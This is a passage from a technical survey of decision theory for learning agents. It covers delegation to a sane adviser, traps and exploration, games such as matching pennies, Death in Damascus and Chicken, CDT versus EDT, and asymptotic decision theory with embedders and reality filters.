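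The agent can therefore delegate instead of acting itself. The adviser then acts, and the agent sees the action and its result. The adviser must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every situation has at least a small chance of taking the best action. It can otherwise be a poor decision-maker, and the agent can learn to outperform it.

The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and the adviser. It chooses one by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a limited period. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because a sane adviser never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser. In the example, each action is fatal under one hypothesis, so neither passes the check. The adviser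 then takes a. Since a sane adviser would never do this if a were fatal, the agent can rule out the hypothesis under which it is and take a by itself.

Kosoy proves bounds on the agent's losses and on how often it delegates to the adviser. If the agent's planning period becomes 16 times as long, the bound on the number of delegations only doubles, and the bound on the average loss per round halves. Earlier versions needed stronger assumptions about the adviser. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required the adviser to be more likely to choose the best action than any other. It also covered the possibility that someone manipulates or replaces the adviser, but only if the adviser is extremely averse to this.

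Kosoy's result covers finitely many states, so an agent with enough time could eventually ask about all of them. Cohen and colleagues drop this restriction with an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. They prefer deferral to a veto by the mentor, because a mentor who would never think of a complicated and dangerous plan may also fail to recognise it as dangerous.

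Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes cannot happen. Their 2025 work with Liévano-Karim allows infinitely many states by assuming that what the agent learns in one situation also applies, less reliably, to similar ones. The agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and both its average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of asking tend to zero.

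None of these results is about logical inductors. An adviser's action could settle conditional contracts without the agent risking the action. But the adviser chooses when to act, so the market might misprice what would happen if the agent acted. If the adviser takes the ten-dollar bill only when it knows the bill is genuine, the bill will turn out to be genuine every time the adviser takes it.

### Traps depend on how we divide up uncertainty

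In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Kosoy also questions what it means for an environment to contain a trap. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70 percent and action B with probability 50 percent, and each otherwise leads to hell. If we treat this as one environment with random outcomes, A is the right choice and there is nothing more to learn.

We can also treat it as a mixture of environments in which each action has a fixed result. In some of them A leads to hell and B to heaven, and in others the results are reversed. No policy does well in all of these environments, so the agent faces a trap. Yet its overall beliefs are the same as before, and A is still the best choice.

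For this reason, Kosoy doesn't think we can realistically design an agent that is almost certain to deal with every trap. A better aim is an agent that acts optimally given its designers' beliefs, and an adviser lets the designers pass on those beliefs without writing them all down. Exploration steps are still a problem, because however we divide up the uncertainty, they can make an agent take an action that it already believes is almost certainly disastrous.

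Kosoy gives a practical reason for using algorithms that explore at random. Finding the best policy given one's beliefs can take far too much computation, while sampling a hypothesis and acting on it can be fast.

### Letting simpler agents take the risk

The commenter who pointed out that an agent can learn from simpler versions of itself also used this point to defend exploration against the objection that it leads to certain ruin. Any one of these agents might ruin itself by exploring, but few will, and the others can learn from the mistakes of those that do.

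If each agent explores a fatal action with a probability of 5 percent, about one in twenty is lost. With density-zero exploration, the share lost tends to zero. But the agents' decisions must be separate problems, so that one agent's ruin leaves the next agent's options unchanged. This is true of the two bills, where each day has its own program and its own payoff. If a single agent makes all the decisions, the first fatal exploration prevents it from making any more. It must also be possible to calculate what a simpler agent would experience. The market can calculate what a smaller program would receive in a fully specified problem, but this won't reveal an unknown fact about the physical world.

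### Whether an agent would keep its exploration step

Appel expects that any agent that can rewrite its own code will eventually remove its exploration step because exploring risks catastrophe. For AIXI, this follows from its definition, because it already uses the policy that is best according to its own beliefs and so can't expect to gain from sometimes doing something else.

Another commenter replied that an agent would keep the step if exploration was useful and the agent could recognise this. The clearest example is the chicken rule, which a sound agent never has to act on but needs in order to reason about actions it doesn't take. The commenter compared keeping the rule to Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. In that problem, what a person would do on seeing a full box affects whether the box is full. Similarly, what an agent would do if it found a proof about its own action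 affects how well it can reason when it finds no such proof.

The commenter thought that the same probably applies to exploration, but the case seems weaker. A sound agent loses nothing by keeping the chicken rule, whereas an exploration step regularly makes an agent do things it expects to go badly. The agent also has to judge the step using the beliefs that exploration is supposed to correct. If the wealthy trader's bets have led the agent to believe that the ten is worthless and always will be, exploring the ten looks like a loss of 0.5 each time with no benefit, so the agent has good reason to delete the step.

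## Randomising against opponents

An agent that judges its exploration step by its own beliefs may decide to delete it. But in some games, the agent itself expects to do better by acting unpredictably, because another player gains by guessing what the agent will do.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, an agent and an opponent each show heads or tails. The opponent wins if the coins match, and the agent wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. An agent that always shows heads, or follows any other pattern the opponent can work out, loses every game once the opponent has noticed.

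To avoid patterns, the agent can use the diagonal rule with p = 1/2. It shows heads if its market's price for "A_n = heads" is below 1/2 and tails otherwise. As with any diagonal action, the price then converges to p.

An agent may end up with this rule by maximising expected utility. Suppose the opponent shows heads with probability x, the market's price for "A_n = heads". The agent wins with probability 1 − x if it shows heads and with probability x if it shows tails. If its estimates are right, it prefers heads exactly when x is below one half.

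How often the opponent wins depends on what it can do with the prices:

| What the opponent shows | Share of games it wins |
|---|---|
| Heads, with a probability that varies continuously with the market's prices | about half |
| The side that the market thinks more likely | none |
| The side that the agent's program returns | all |

The first opponent uses the prices as a trader does. Its share of wins comes arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often, and converges to one half if we count only days far enough apart for earlier results to be known. The second opponent always shows the more likely side, which seems sensible, but the agent always shows the less likely one. If the price of "heads" is 49.99 cents, this opponent shows tails and the agent shows heads.

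After a few losses, the second opponent might try the less likely side instead. It would then win every game, because it would make the same comparison as the agent's program. Against an opponent who can compute the price this precisely, the agent would need another source of randomness, such as a physical coin.

### An appointment with Death

In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death goes to the city where it predicts he will be, and he dies if the prediction is right. Deciding on either city therefore gives him a reason to choose the other.

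Alex Appel works through a similar game in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a 2018 forum post. In terms of the story, the traveller gets a utility of 1 if he survives, a small amount such as 0.1 if he dies in Damascus, and 0 if he dies in Aleppo. He uses a logical inductor and density-zero exploration, and he faces the choice every day. Death can calculate which city has the higher expected utility for the traveller, but can't foresee his exploration.

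If neither side could foresee the other's choice, the traveller could pick each city half the time and get about 0.53 on average. But against this Death, he ends up staying in Damascus almost every day and getting 0.1.

If the traveller goes to Aleppo only when he explores, he survives every time, so his estimate for Aleppo rises towards 1. He then starts going there deliberately and finds Death waiting, which lowers the estimate. It settles at 0.1, where the two cities are equally good. At that point, about one in ten visits to Aleppo is an exploration, which he survives, and the rest are deliberate. Explorations take up a vanishing share of all days, so visits to Aleppo do too.

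### When to be predictable

A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* described policies as making or cutting logical links, and gave both games as cases where the agent should cut the link. A diagonal action cuts the link as long as Death can't reproduce the calculation that produces it.

With a partner, the same behaviour can lower the agent's score. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 1 point and can give up 1 point to give the other player 2. Suppose the partner cooperates only if it is at least 95 percent sure that the agent will. An agent that always cooperates gets 2 points. If the agent instead uses a diagonal action to cooperate half the time, the partner never cooperates and the agent averages 0.5 points. The diagonal action therefore lowers the agent's average by 1.5 points in this game, although it raises the average from 0 to 0.5 in matching pennies.

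A little unpredictability does no harm, as with the predictor that filled the closed box at 95 percent. If the agent uses a diagonal action to cooperate 96 percent of the time, the partner still cooperates, and the agent averages 2.04 points.

The commenter wanted an agent to choose its links by their usefulness, but saw that this brings back an old problem. Before choosing, the agent needs to know what would happen if it were linked to something, and it can't learn this from exploration for links that exploration cuts.

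### The evil problem

Some agents behave as if they were randomising even though their programs contain no diagonal clause. The forum user drnickbone's "evil" problem shows how. An agent takes one of two boxes. Omega, a reliable predictor, has put $1,000 in the box it expects the agent to leave. One of the boxes is also shiny, which makes it worth $10 to the agent.

Suppose the agent values each box by what it would get from taking it, given what Omega has already put inside. It doesn't need to explore to learn these values, since it can calculate later what the other box contained. Let s be the probability that the agent takes the shiny box. Then:

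- The plain box is worth 1,000 · s dollars on average, because it is full when Omega expects the agent to take the shiny one.
- The shiny box is worth 10 + 1,000 · (1 − s) dollars.

The two values are equal when s = 0.505. If the market's price for "the agent takes the shiny box" is higher than this, the plain box looks better and the agent takes it. If the price is lower, the agent takes the shiny box. So the sentence is a diagonal sentence with p = 0.505, even though the agent's program only picks the larger of two expected values. The price converges to 0.505, both boxes look worth about $505, and no trader can predict which estimate will be higher.

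The agent gets $10 about half the time and nothing otherwise. Its average is $5.05, far below $505. An evidential agent does a little better if Omega also foresees any exploration. The plain box is then empty whenever the agent takes it, so the agent always takes the shiny one and gets $10.

In the original version, Omega predicts what one particular decision procedure would choose, regardless of who is choosing. An agent with a different procedure can take the plain box and get $1,000. The original evil problem is designed to make one procedure do badly, yet it counts as fair if fairness only requires that everyone who takes the same action gets the same result. If Omega instead predicts whoever is choosing, nobody gets more than $10, and the procedure is no longer at a special disadvantage.

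### Equilibria in repeated games

Death and Omega are both stronger than the agent, but Appel's post is mainly about games between agents of similar strength, where it uses two concepts from game theory.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, possibly random ones, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows the players' actions to depend on each other. For example, a referee could draw a combination of actions from a known distribution and tell each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which the referee draws each player's action independently.

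The game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, shows the difference. Suppose that swerving is worth 0.8, going straight is worth 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash is worth 0 to both drivers. There are three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. In the third, each driver independently swerves 80 percent of the time, so they crash in 4 percent of games and average 0.8. If the drivers instead follow a traffic light that randomly signals one of them to go straight and the other to swerve, with equal chances for each driver, they average 0.9. Neither has a reason to disobey, so this is a correlated equilibrium, but it isn't one of the three Nash equilibria.

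Players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a referee if they learn from experience. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) studied two players who meet repeatedly, each making calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and choosing the best action for the current round given the forecast. If the frequencies of play converge, even if only along a subsequence of rounds, the limit is a correlated equilibrium. They also showed that for every correlated equilibrium, there are calibrated forecasts that lead to it.

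A logical inductor's prices are calibrated in a suitable sense, so Appel adapts this proof. There are finitely many players, each with finitely many actions. Each player uses a logical inductor with density-zero exploration and usually takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility. Appel also has to assume "no subjective dependencies", meaning that, in the limit, a player's probabilities for the others' moves don't depend on which action the player takes.

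The proof then goes like this:

1. Record how often each combination of moves has occurred so far. These frequencies lie in a bounded space, so along some sequence of days they converge to a limit.
2. Divide all possible price lists into finitely many small regions. The regions overlap and have blurred edges, because traders can't respond to a sharp boundary.
3. If an action isn't a best response to any prices in a region, the player takes it there on only a vanishing share of days.
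4. On days when prices are in a given region, the players' moves occur about as often as those prices predict. The error is at most about the size of the region.
5. So, on the days when a player takes some action, the frequencies of the other players' moves are a weighted average of forecasts to which that action was a best response.
6. If an action is a best response to each of several forecasts, it is also a best response to their average. The action is therefore a best response to what the others actually did on those days. When this is true for every action and every player, the limit is a correlated equilibrium.

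The last step needs the extra assumption. *Two Notions of Best Response* distinguishes causal best responses, which take the others' moves as fixed, from evidential ones, which use the probabilities conditional on the player's own action. Only causal best responses are guaranteed to remain best responses after averaging.

The post illustrates this with a wizard who curses the player 80 percent of the time on even days and 50 percent of the time on odd days. Eating a toad weakens the curse but is unpleasant. Suppose eating it is worth 0.1 if the player is cursed and 0.9 if not, while not eating it is worth 0 if the player is cursed and 1 if not. On even days, eating has an expected value of 0.26, compared with 0.2 for not eating, so the player almost always eats. On odd days, both options have an expected value of 0.5, and the player eats half the time.

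Eating is never the worse choice, but it looks worse when we combine the two kinds of days. The player was cursed on 70 percent of the days when it ate a toad and on about half of the other days, so the averages are 0.34 for eating and 0.5 for not eating. An evidential comparison attributes this difference to eating the toad. A causal comparison holds the curse rate at 70 percent, and not eating on those days would have brought only 0.3. If the player's action doesn't affect its forecast of the other players, the evidential and causal best responses are the same within each region, and Appel can use the causal one for the averaging.

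### Why only "kinda"

Without the assumption, play can settle on something that is neither a Nash nor a correlated equilibrium. This happens in a version of Death in Damascus where the traveller's own action changes his forecast of where Death will be. He expects Death in Damascus if he stays, and gives a probability of about 0.9 to Death being in Aleppo if he goes there.

Appel expects the assumption to hold if all players are bad enough at predicting each other. A commenter asked for a proof in any non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players, but the post doesn't contain one. Exact copies wouldn't work as an example, because two agents that run the same program on the same inputs always make the same move. It is therefore unclear when logical inductors meet the theorem's condition that players can't predict each other.

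The second qualification is that the result might be too weak. Agents with logical inductors might usually reach a Nash equilibrium. The theorem would still hold, because every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but it would leave out the more interesting fact. Appel doubts that agents usually do this, because some games have only one Nash equilibrium and it is unstable. If the players are slightly away from it, their best responses take them further away.

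Chicken gives a more concrete reason for doubt. Player A's market might contain a wealthy trader that holds down the expected utility of swerving on even days, while player B's market contains one that does the same on odd days. A would then go straight on even days, and B would learn to swerve on those days. On odd days they would swap roles. The players would be using the date to coordinate, although nobody designed them to. This pattern would probably continue after the two traders had lost their money, because a player who explores going straight on the wrong day crashes.

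Appel calls the example contrived and has no proof that such patterns are common. The pattern is less strange than it may seem, though, since each day's play is a Nash equilibrium of Chicken, and alternating is a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, describe a learning process in which the frequencies of play always approach a mixture of Nash equilibria. All players in that process respond to the same public forecast, which comes from a deterministic method that satisfies a weaker form of calibration. Appel's players each have their own market, so this result doesn't apply to them directly.

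Nobody has a full account of where play ends up, even for simpler learners. In *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) list this among the most fundamental open questions in game theory and disprove a conjecture that would have answered it for one standard model.

### Knowing one's own odds

Appel assumes that an agent's action tells it nothing about the other players. In a 2017 post, *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Abram Demski argued that an agent gets something close to this by knowing itself well. The post compares causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) using the same causal diagram for both.

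A causal agent cuts the links between an action and its causes before evaluating the action, while an evidential agent leaves them in place. The two can therefore disagree only if the action reveals something about a cause that the agent hasn't observed.

Demski puts a node for the agent's decision into the diagram. The decision is a mixed strategy, which means a list of probabilities for the possible actions, and the action is a random draw from the list. He then makes four assumptions:

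- Both agents use the same diagram, and its causal links are consistent with the probabilities.
- Every action has at least some minimum probability, and an action may have more than the minimum only if its expected utility is the highest.
- The agent knows which mixed strategy it will choose, and that strategy is still acceptable to it given this knowledge. Philosophers call such a decision ratifiable.
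- Nothing except the mixed strategy causes the action.

In the proof, the agent already knows its mixed strategy, so it learns nothing more from the result of the draw about anything that influenced the strategy. The evidential and causal expectations are therefore the same, and evidential and causal agents can consistently choose the same mixed strategies.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent knows that it takes only the closed box with 99 percent probability, and that the predictor fills the box with 99 percent probability for such an agent. The result of the agent's random draw doesn't affect whether the box is filled, so taking only the closed box has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $991,000. Both kinds of agent prefer both boxes, so neither accepts the strategy. The only consistent strategy is to take both boxes as often as the rules allow,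 and the closed box is then usually empty. In matching pennies, against an opponent who knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of the draw, the only consistent strategy is to play heads and tails with equal probability.

Demski accepts these results. He concludes that searching for better counterfactuals won't produce agents that do well in Newcomb's problem or the prisoner's dilemma, and that such problems require updateless reasoning, bargaining or predictable exploration.

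The argument leaves ties open and lets self-knowledge settle them, whereas a real program breaks ties in its own fixed way. Demski answers this possible objection with a second version, in which the agent's probabilities are a continuous function of its beliefs and the agent knows its strategy only approximately. The gap between the two kinds of expectation shrinks to zero as the agent's self-knowledge improves. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that consistent strategies exist, though in this version the causal and evidential strategies need not be close to each other.

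Philosophers have also questioned whether mixed decisions rescue causal decision theory. Andy Egan described cases like Death in Damascus, in which making a choice is evidence that the choice is bad. Arntzenius and Wallace replied that deliberation in such cases should end in a mixed decision. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that their proposal miscalculates expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers an alternative by Joyce.

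### The premise that carries the argument

The argument depends most on the fourth assumption, which Demski calls implementability. In a 2018 follow-up, *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*, he describes it as his "shakiest assumption".

In matching pennies, for example, if the opponent can compute the agent's market prices, the exact price determines both coins. The agent may know that it shows heads half the time, but it can't infer from this what the opponent will show today. An evidential agent reasons that the coins will match whichever side it picks, so it expects a payoff of 0 from either choice. A causal agent treats the opponent's coin as fixed and equally likely to be heads or tails, so it expects 0.5 from either choice.

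Demski adds a third option, refusing to play, which is worth 0.25. The evidential agent refuses, while the causal agent keeps playing because it expects 0.5, and loses every time. Sam Eisenstat would call this environment unfair, but Demski blames the causal agent's counterfactuals. He proposes that a learning agent's counterfactuals should never be wrong in a way that an efficient trader could systematically correct. Expecting 0.5 from a game that always yields 0 fails this test.

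He defends implementability by arguing that problems which violate it usually have the wrong causal diagram. An agent that experimented with its coin would find that the opponent's coin always changed too. It should therefore treat the opponent's move as an effect of its own move, and a causal agent would then also expect 0.

A commenter objected with the example of two copies of a deterministic agent that are far apart and have the same information. Their actions are perfectly correlated, but neither can be an effect of the other. Demski replied that he means logical rather than physical causation, and that an agent should think of itself as controlling what its copy does. This still seems to produce a loop if each copy controls the other. Treating both actions as a single logical fact avoids the loop for exact copies, but not for players who are merely similar.

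The defence also makes the theorem less surprising. If an agent must count everything that reliably accompanies its action as an effect of that action, causal decision theory already differs little from evidential decision theory. Someone who cares about physical causes has little reason to accept that rule.

Demski became "much less optimistic" about the general argument because of the blackmailer who sends a letter only if either a disaster has happened or the agent will pay, but not both. His diagrams can't represent this problem. A causal agent refuses to pay and an evidential agent pays. Each correctly predicts what happens after its usual action, so experience doesn't correct either one. Intuitively, paying doesn't prevent the disaster, but Demski couldn't say how an agent would learn this.

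The minimum probability for every action is easier to replace. The agent already knows the structure of the problem, so it doesn't need the minimum for learning. Only the evidential agent needs it at all, because its estimates are undefined for actions of probability zero. Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* defines these estimates as limits of the estimates for strategies that give every action a positive probability. An agent using this method can take the ten-dollar bill every time without exploring the five-dollar bill.

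Demski points out that this doesn't help an agent that has to discover how its environment works, for example whether red doors hide monsters that can destroy the universe. The limit gives the agent a well-defined estimate for opening a door, but the estimate still depends on the agent's initial beliefs about the monsters.

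## Learning by optimism instead of forced exploration

An agent may never try an action it underestimates, but it will try one it overestimates and can then correct the mistake. Two designs use this difference by having the agent act on whichever model or hypothesis predicts the best outcome and drop it if the prediction turns out to be false. The agent's program therefore needs no exploration step.

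Without optimism, even a market trained on counterfactual questions can get stuck. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposed giving every trader a possible action as an extra input. The agent has a separate list of prices for each action and takes the action with the highest expected utility. A trader's budget depends only on the predictions it made when given the action the agent actually took. When the agent chooses between the two bills, a trader could predict correctly when given the five and predict a utility of 0 when given the ten. As long as the agent takes the five, the false predictions don't reduce the trader's budget. Benson-Tilsen thought the scheme probably had this kind of problem and offered it as a baseline.

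### Models with a slot for the agent

Asymptotic decision theory dates from late 2016, some months after the evidential agent with exploration steps. Alex Appel described a modified version in a 2018 forum post, *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*.

Its central concept is the embedder, a model of the environment with an empty slot for an agent. Given a strategy to fill the slot, such as "always take the ten", the embedder returns a utility, which may be partly random. The designer gives the agent finite lists of embedders and strategies, along with a logical inductor that learns each day's actual utility by the next day. The inductor estimates how well every strategy does in every embedder. An embedder's promise is the highest expected utility of any strategy in it.

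On each day, the agent does the following:

1. It plugs itself into every embedder and compares the expected result with the utility that the market expects it to get in reality. If the two differ by more than a small tolerance, it discards the embedder for that day.
2. It picks the remaining embedder with the highest promise.
3. It follows the strategy that does best in that embedder.

Appel calls the first step the reality filter. Its tolerance shrinks towards zero over time. In the exact version, an embedder's weight falls continuously from 1 to 0 as the mismatch grows, and the agent multiplies each promise by the corresponding weight before comparing them.

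Suppose the agent has three embedders for the problem with the two bills:

| Embedder | Taking the five | Taking the ten | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| Worthless ten | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Lucky five | $20 | $10 | $20 |

The agent starts with "lucky five", which has the highest promise, so it takes the five and gets $5. The market learns to expect this. "Lucky five" then fails the reality filter because it gives $20 to an agent that takes the five, while the other two embedders correctly give $5. The agent next acts on "face value" because $10 is more than $5, so it takes the ten and gets $10. "Worthless ten" then fails because it gives nothing to an agent that takes the ten.

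A wealthy trader can't keep the promise of "face value" low forever. In this embedder, the payoff from taking the ten is the result of a calculation, which the market can check even if the agent takes the five. A trader who bets that the payoff is $0 therefore loses money, whereas a contract conditional on taking the ten would be void. But the designer must supply an accurate embedder.

"Lucky five" passes the filter again once the agent reliably takes the ten, because it correctly predicts $10 for that action. It still predicts $20 for taking the five. Let p be the price of "the agent takes the five". The expected result is 10 + 10p dollars in "lucky five" and 10 − 5p dollars in reality, a mismatch of 15p. The agent goes back to the five exactly when p is below a threshold that shrinks with the tolerance. Taking the five is thus a diagonal action with a threshold that tends to zero. The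 agent's optimism leads to something like density-zero exploration, but only of actions that one of its embedders overrates.

### One box or two

In Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor has less computing power than the agent, the agent learned from exploration to take both boxes. Appel uses a version that pays $1,000 for taking both boxes, plus $1,000,000 times the predictor's probability that the agent takes only the closed box.

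One embedder for this problem plugs the strategy into both the choice and the predictor's calculation. "Always take only the closed box" then earns $1,000,000 and "always take both" earns $1,000, so an agent that uses this embedder learns to one-box. Appel was about 90 percent confident that the theory also handles the blackmailer's letter and Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town.

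The outcome depends on which other embedders are on the list. Suppose one of them changes the agent's choice but keeps q, the predictor's probability that the real agent will one-box. This embedder also matches reality when we plug in the real agent. It assigns taking both boxes a payoff of 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars, which is more than $1,000,000 if q is above 0.999. The agent then takes both boxes above that threshold and one-boxes below it, so q settles at 0.999. The agent averages about $999,001, so the extra embedder costs it very little.

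Asymptotic decision theory does not pay in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that had not yet learned how a coin landed would have wanted to commit to paying. A commenter suggested using little computing power to choose a strategy and more to carry it out, as Demski's two-stage agent does.

### The button that might stop giving shocks

The restriction to finitely many embedders is hard to remove. Appel imagines a button and an infinite list of embedders. In the first embedder, pressing the button brings a utility of 1 every time. In the next, the first press gives an electric shock and all later presses bring 1. Another has two shocks before the rewards begin, and so on. In reality, the button always gives a shock. After any number of shocks, some embedder is consistent with all of them and predicts a utility of 1 for the next press, so the agent keeps pressing.

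A commenter proposed reducing the promises of more complex embedders, as some algorithms for infinite bandit problems do. Suppose leaving the button alone is worth 0.5, and an embedder with k shocks has its promise reduced by 0.1 times the base-2 logarithm of k + 1. After 31 shocks, the best remaining promise is at most 0.5, and the agent can stop. But if the button would have started giving rewards after 40 shocks, the agent never finds out.

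The theory also treats each day's choice separately, so it doesn't cover plans that take several days.

### A theorem that was false

The original paper on asymptotic decision theory included a theorem that an agent with the true embedder does at least as well, on average in the long run, as any strategy on its list. Appel found that the theorem is false. Its proof shows that the agent ends up choosing among equally good strategies, then assumes that a mixture of them must be equally good too.

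Suppose an agent has to make the same move as an opponent who uses the same probabilities. "Always left" and "always right" each give a utility of 1. Because they are equally good, the paper's choice rule, which varies continuously with the estimates, gives each a probability of one half. The players then match only half the time, so the agent gets an average utility of 0.5. One of the theory's developers agreed that this was an error in the proof.

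Appel's second counterexample was the evil problem, in which the box the agent leaves is always the better one. The developer didn't accept it, because the original paper considers a limit of agents, and this limit may not be computable, in which case Omega could not run it to make a prediction.

The theorem already applied to few problems, because it required embedders to respond continuously to the agent's behaviour and strategies and payoffs to converge. Appel notes that even predicting a sequence of bits doesn't meet these conditions.

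Appel then tried to exclude evil problems by defining a regret-free embedder as one where an agent that optimises for it does at least as well as an agent that optimises for any other. The original evil problem fails this test because an agent that optimised for the wrong embedder could take the box that Omega doesn't expect and get $1,000. The definition still isn't suitable for general use, because some regret-free environments systematically favour one decision procedure over another. If we instead define the property relative to each agent, simple agents can dismiss reasonable games as unfair to them.

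### Two agents in a game of Chicken

The main objection to asymptotic decision theory came from Chicken. Suppose two identical agents play each other for the same payoffs as before: 0.8 for swerving, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, and 0 for a crash. A forum post from 2017, *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, considers three embedders for this game:

| Embedder | The other driver |
|---|---|
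| Copy | uses the same strategy as the one we plug in |
| Spoofer | knows which strategy we plug in and responds to it |
| Delusion | believes it is playing the real agent, whatever we plug in |

According to the post, all three match reality when we plug in the real agent, so the agent picks the one that predicts the highest payoff. This is "spoofer", in which an agent that always goes straight teaches the other driver to swerve and gets a payoff of 1. The other agent reasons the same way, so both go straight and crash.

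The post considers whether this failure and the success in Agent Simulates Predictor have the same cause. In both problems, the agent assumes that it will get another agent's results if it copies that agent's strategy. If this is right, making the agent more realistic would probably cost it the million dollars. The post ultimately attributes the failure to the reality filter instead, because the filter checks only what happens when we plug in the agent. The post proposes also plugging in the strategy that the agent finally chooses. "Spoofer" would fail this check because "always go straight" gets 1 in "spoofer" and 0 in reality.

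Researchers set the theory aside for a while because of this argument. Appel later replied that the argument confuses two agents. The other driver in "spoofer" considers only one embedder, in which it faces the strategy we plugged in, while the real opponent considers all three. If the real agent always goes straight, it crashes and gets 0. If we plug that strategy into "spoofer", the other driver swerves and the agent gets 1, so "spoofer" fails the ordinary reality filter.

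The developer answered with a version of "spoofer" that responds to the program we plug in. If we plug in the real agent's program, the other driver behaves exactly like the real opponent, so the embedder passes the filter. If we plug in a program that never swerves, the other driver swerves, and the embedder gives a utility of 1. Appel replied that the original paper requires agents that behave almost alike to get almost the same utility, which excludes this embedder. The developer accepted this but noted that the outcome might then depend on whether the agent considers such embedders.

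Chicken remains a problem even with only "copy" and "delusion". Suppose the agent's strategies are to swerve, to go straight, or to use a random number generator and swerve 90 percent of the time. In "copy", always swerving yields 0.8. Swerving 90 percent of the time yields 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent prefers it. But if the agent reliably acts on "copy", the other driver swerves 90 percent of the time, and "delusion" predicts 0.9 for going straight, which gives the agent a reason to switch.

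In the only stable outcome Appel found, the agent acts on "copy" with 90 percent probability and on "delusion" otherwise, and the market can't predict which. The other driver then swerves with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so both embedders estimate a payoff of 0.81. But the two agents choose the same embedder, so whenever they act on "delusion", both go straight and crash. The agent therefore gets only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

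### When causal and evidential estimates agree

A few weeks later, Appel proposed a solution in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), which compares two estimates. The causal estimate, found by plugging "go straight" into "delusion", is 0.81. The evidential estimate, found by plugging in the agent itself and conditioning on its going straight because of "delusion", is 0. Only the evidential estimate correctly describes what happens when the agent makes this choice.

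The agent can't replace every causal estimate with an evidential one. A wealthy trader could hold down the conditional price for an embedder that the agent almost never acts on, as with the ten-dollar bill. Appel adds a second filter, which multiplies the gap between the two estimates by the probability that the agent acts on the embedder. The agent discards the embedder if this product is above the tolerance. An embedder that the agent almost never acts on therefore passes, even if its conditional price is unreliable. In Chicken, the agent can now act on "delusion" only with a probability that shrinks with the tolerance, so it almost always acts on "copy" and gets about 0.81.

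Appel also made the reality filter stricter, so that an embedder must match reality separately for each choice the agent might make, again weighted by how likely the choice is. With both filters, the agent does as well as it would by always choosing the best strategy in the true embedder, apart from a shortfall whose average tends to zero. The argument has three steps:

1. If the agent acts on some embedder, that embedder promises at least about as much as the true one.
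2. The filter for causal and evidential estimates makes this promise close to what the embedder gives the agent itself when it makes this choice.
3. The reality filter makes that amount close to what the agent really gets.

The result assumes that the true embedder is on the list and passes both filters in the limit. It also assumes that the market's estimates of the agent's utility, and of how well the best strategy does in the true embedder, are correct on average in the long run. Outcomes that come in ever larger clusters, like the digits of π in the logical induction paper, could break the second assumption.

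The extra filter seems to undo the agent's success in Agent Simulates Predictor if the list includes the embedder that keeps q fixed. That embedder passes because both estimates for taking both boxes are 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars. The embedder that changes the prediction estimates $1,000,000 for one-boxing, but one-boxing yields only 1,000,000q dollars when the predictor is unsure. As the tolerance shrinks, this embedder fails the filter unless q is very close to 1 or the agent almost never acts on it. If q is very close to 1, taking both boxes looks better, and q falls. The agent ends up taking both boxes on almost all days. This fits the suspicion in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* that a more realistic agent would lose the million.

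Appel wanted to let the list of embedders grow, so that the agent could eventually learn any sufficiently well-behaved computable environment. With N embedders, the small errors that the filters allow can add up to N times the tolerance, so the tolerance has to shrink faster than 1/N. But the market's estimates of the true embedder are imperfect at first, so the agent will discard the true embedder if the tolerance shrinks too quickly. Appel couldn't find a safe rate and thought that the true embedder's mismatch might shrink more slowly than any computable rate.

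### Hypotheses that pay for their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid models of the environment altogether. In their theory, a hypothesis recommends an action each day and promises a reward between 0 and 1, without explaining where the reward comes from. The agent also chooses an action each day and gives an estimate of its reward. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

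- **No overestimation:** the average amount by which its estimates exceed its rewards tends to zero or less.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations on some days, and the total reward on those days must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

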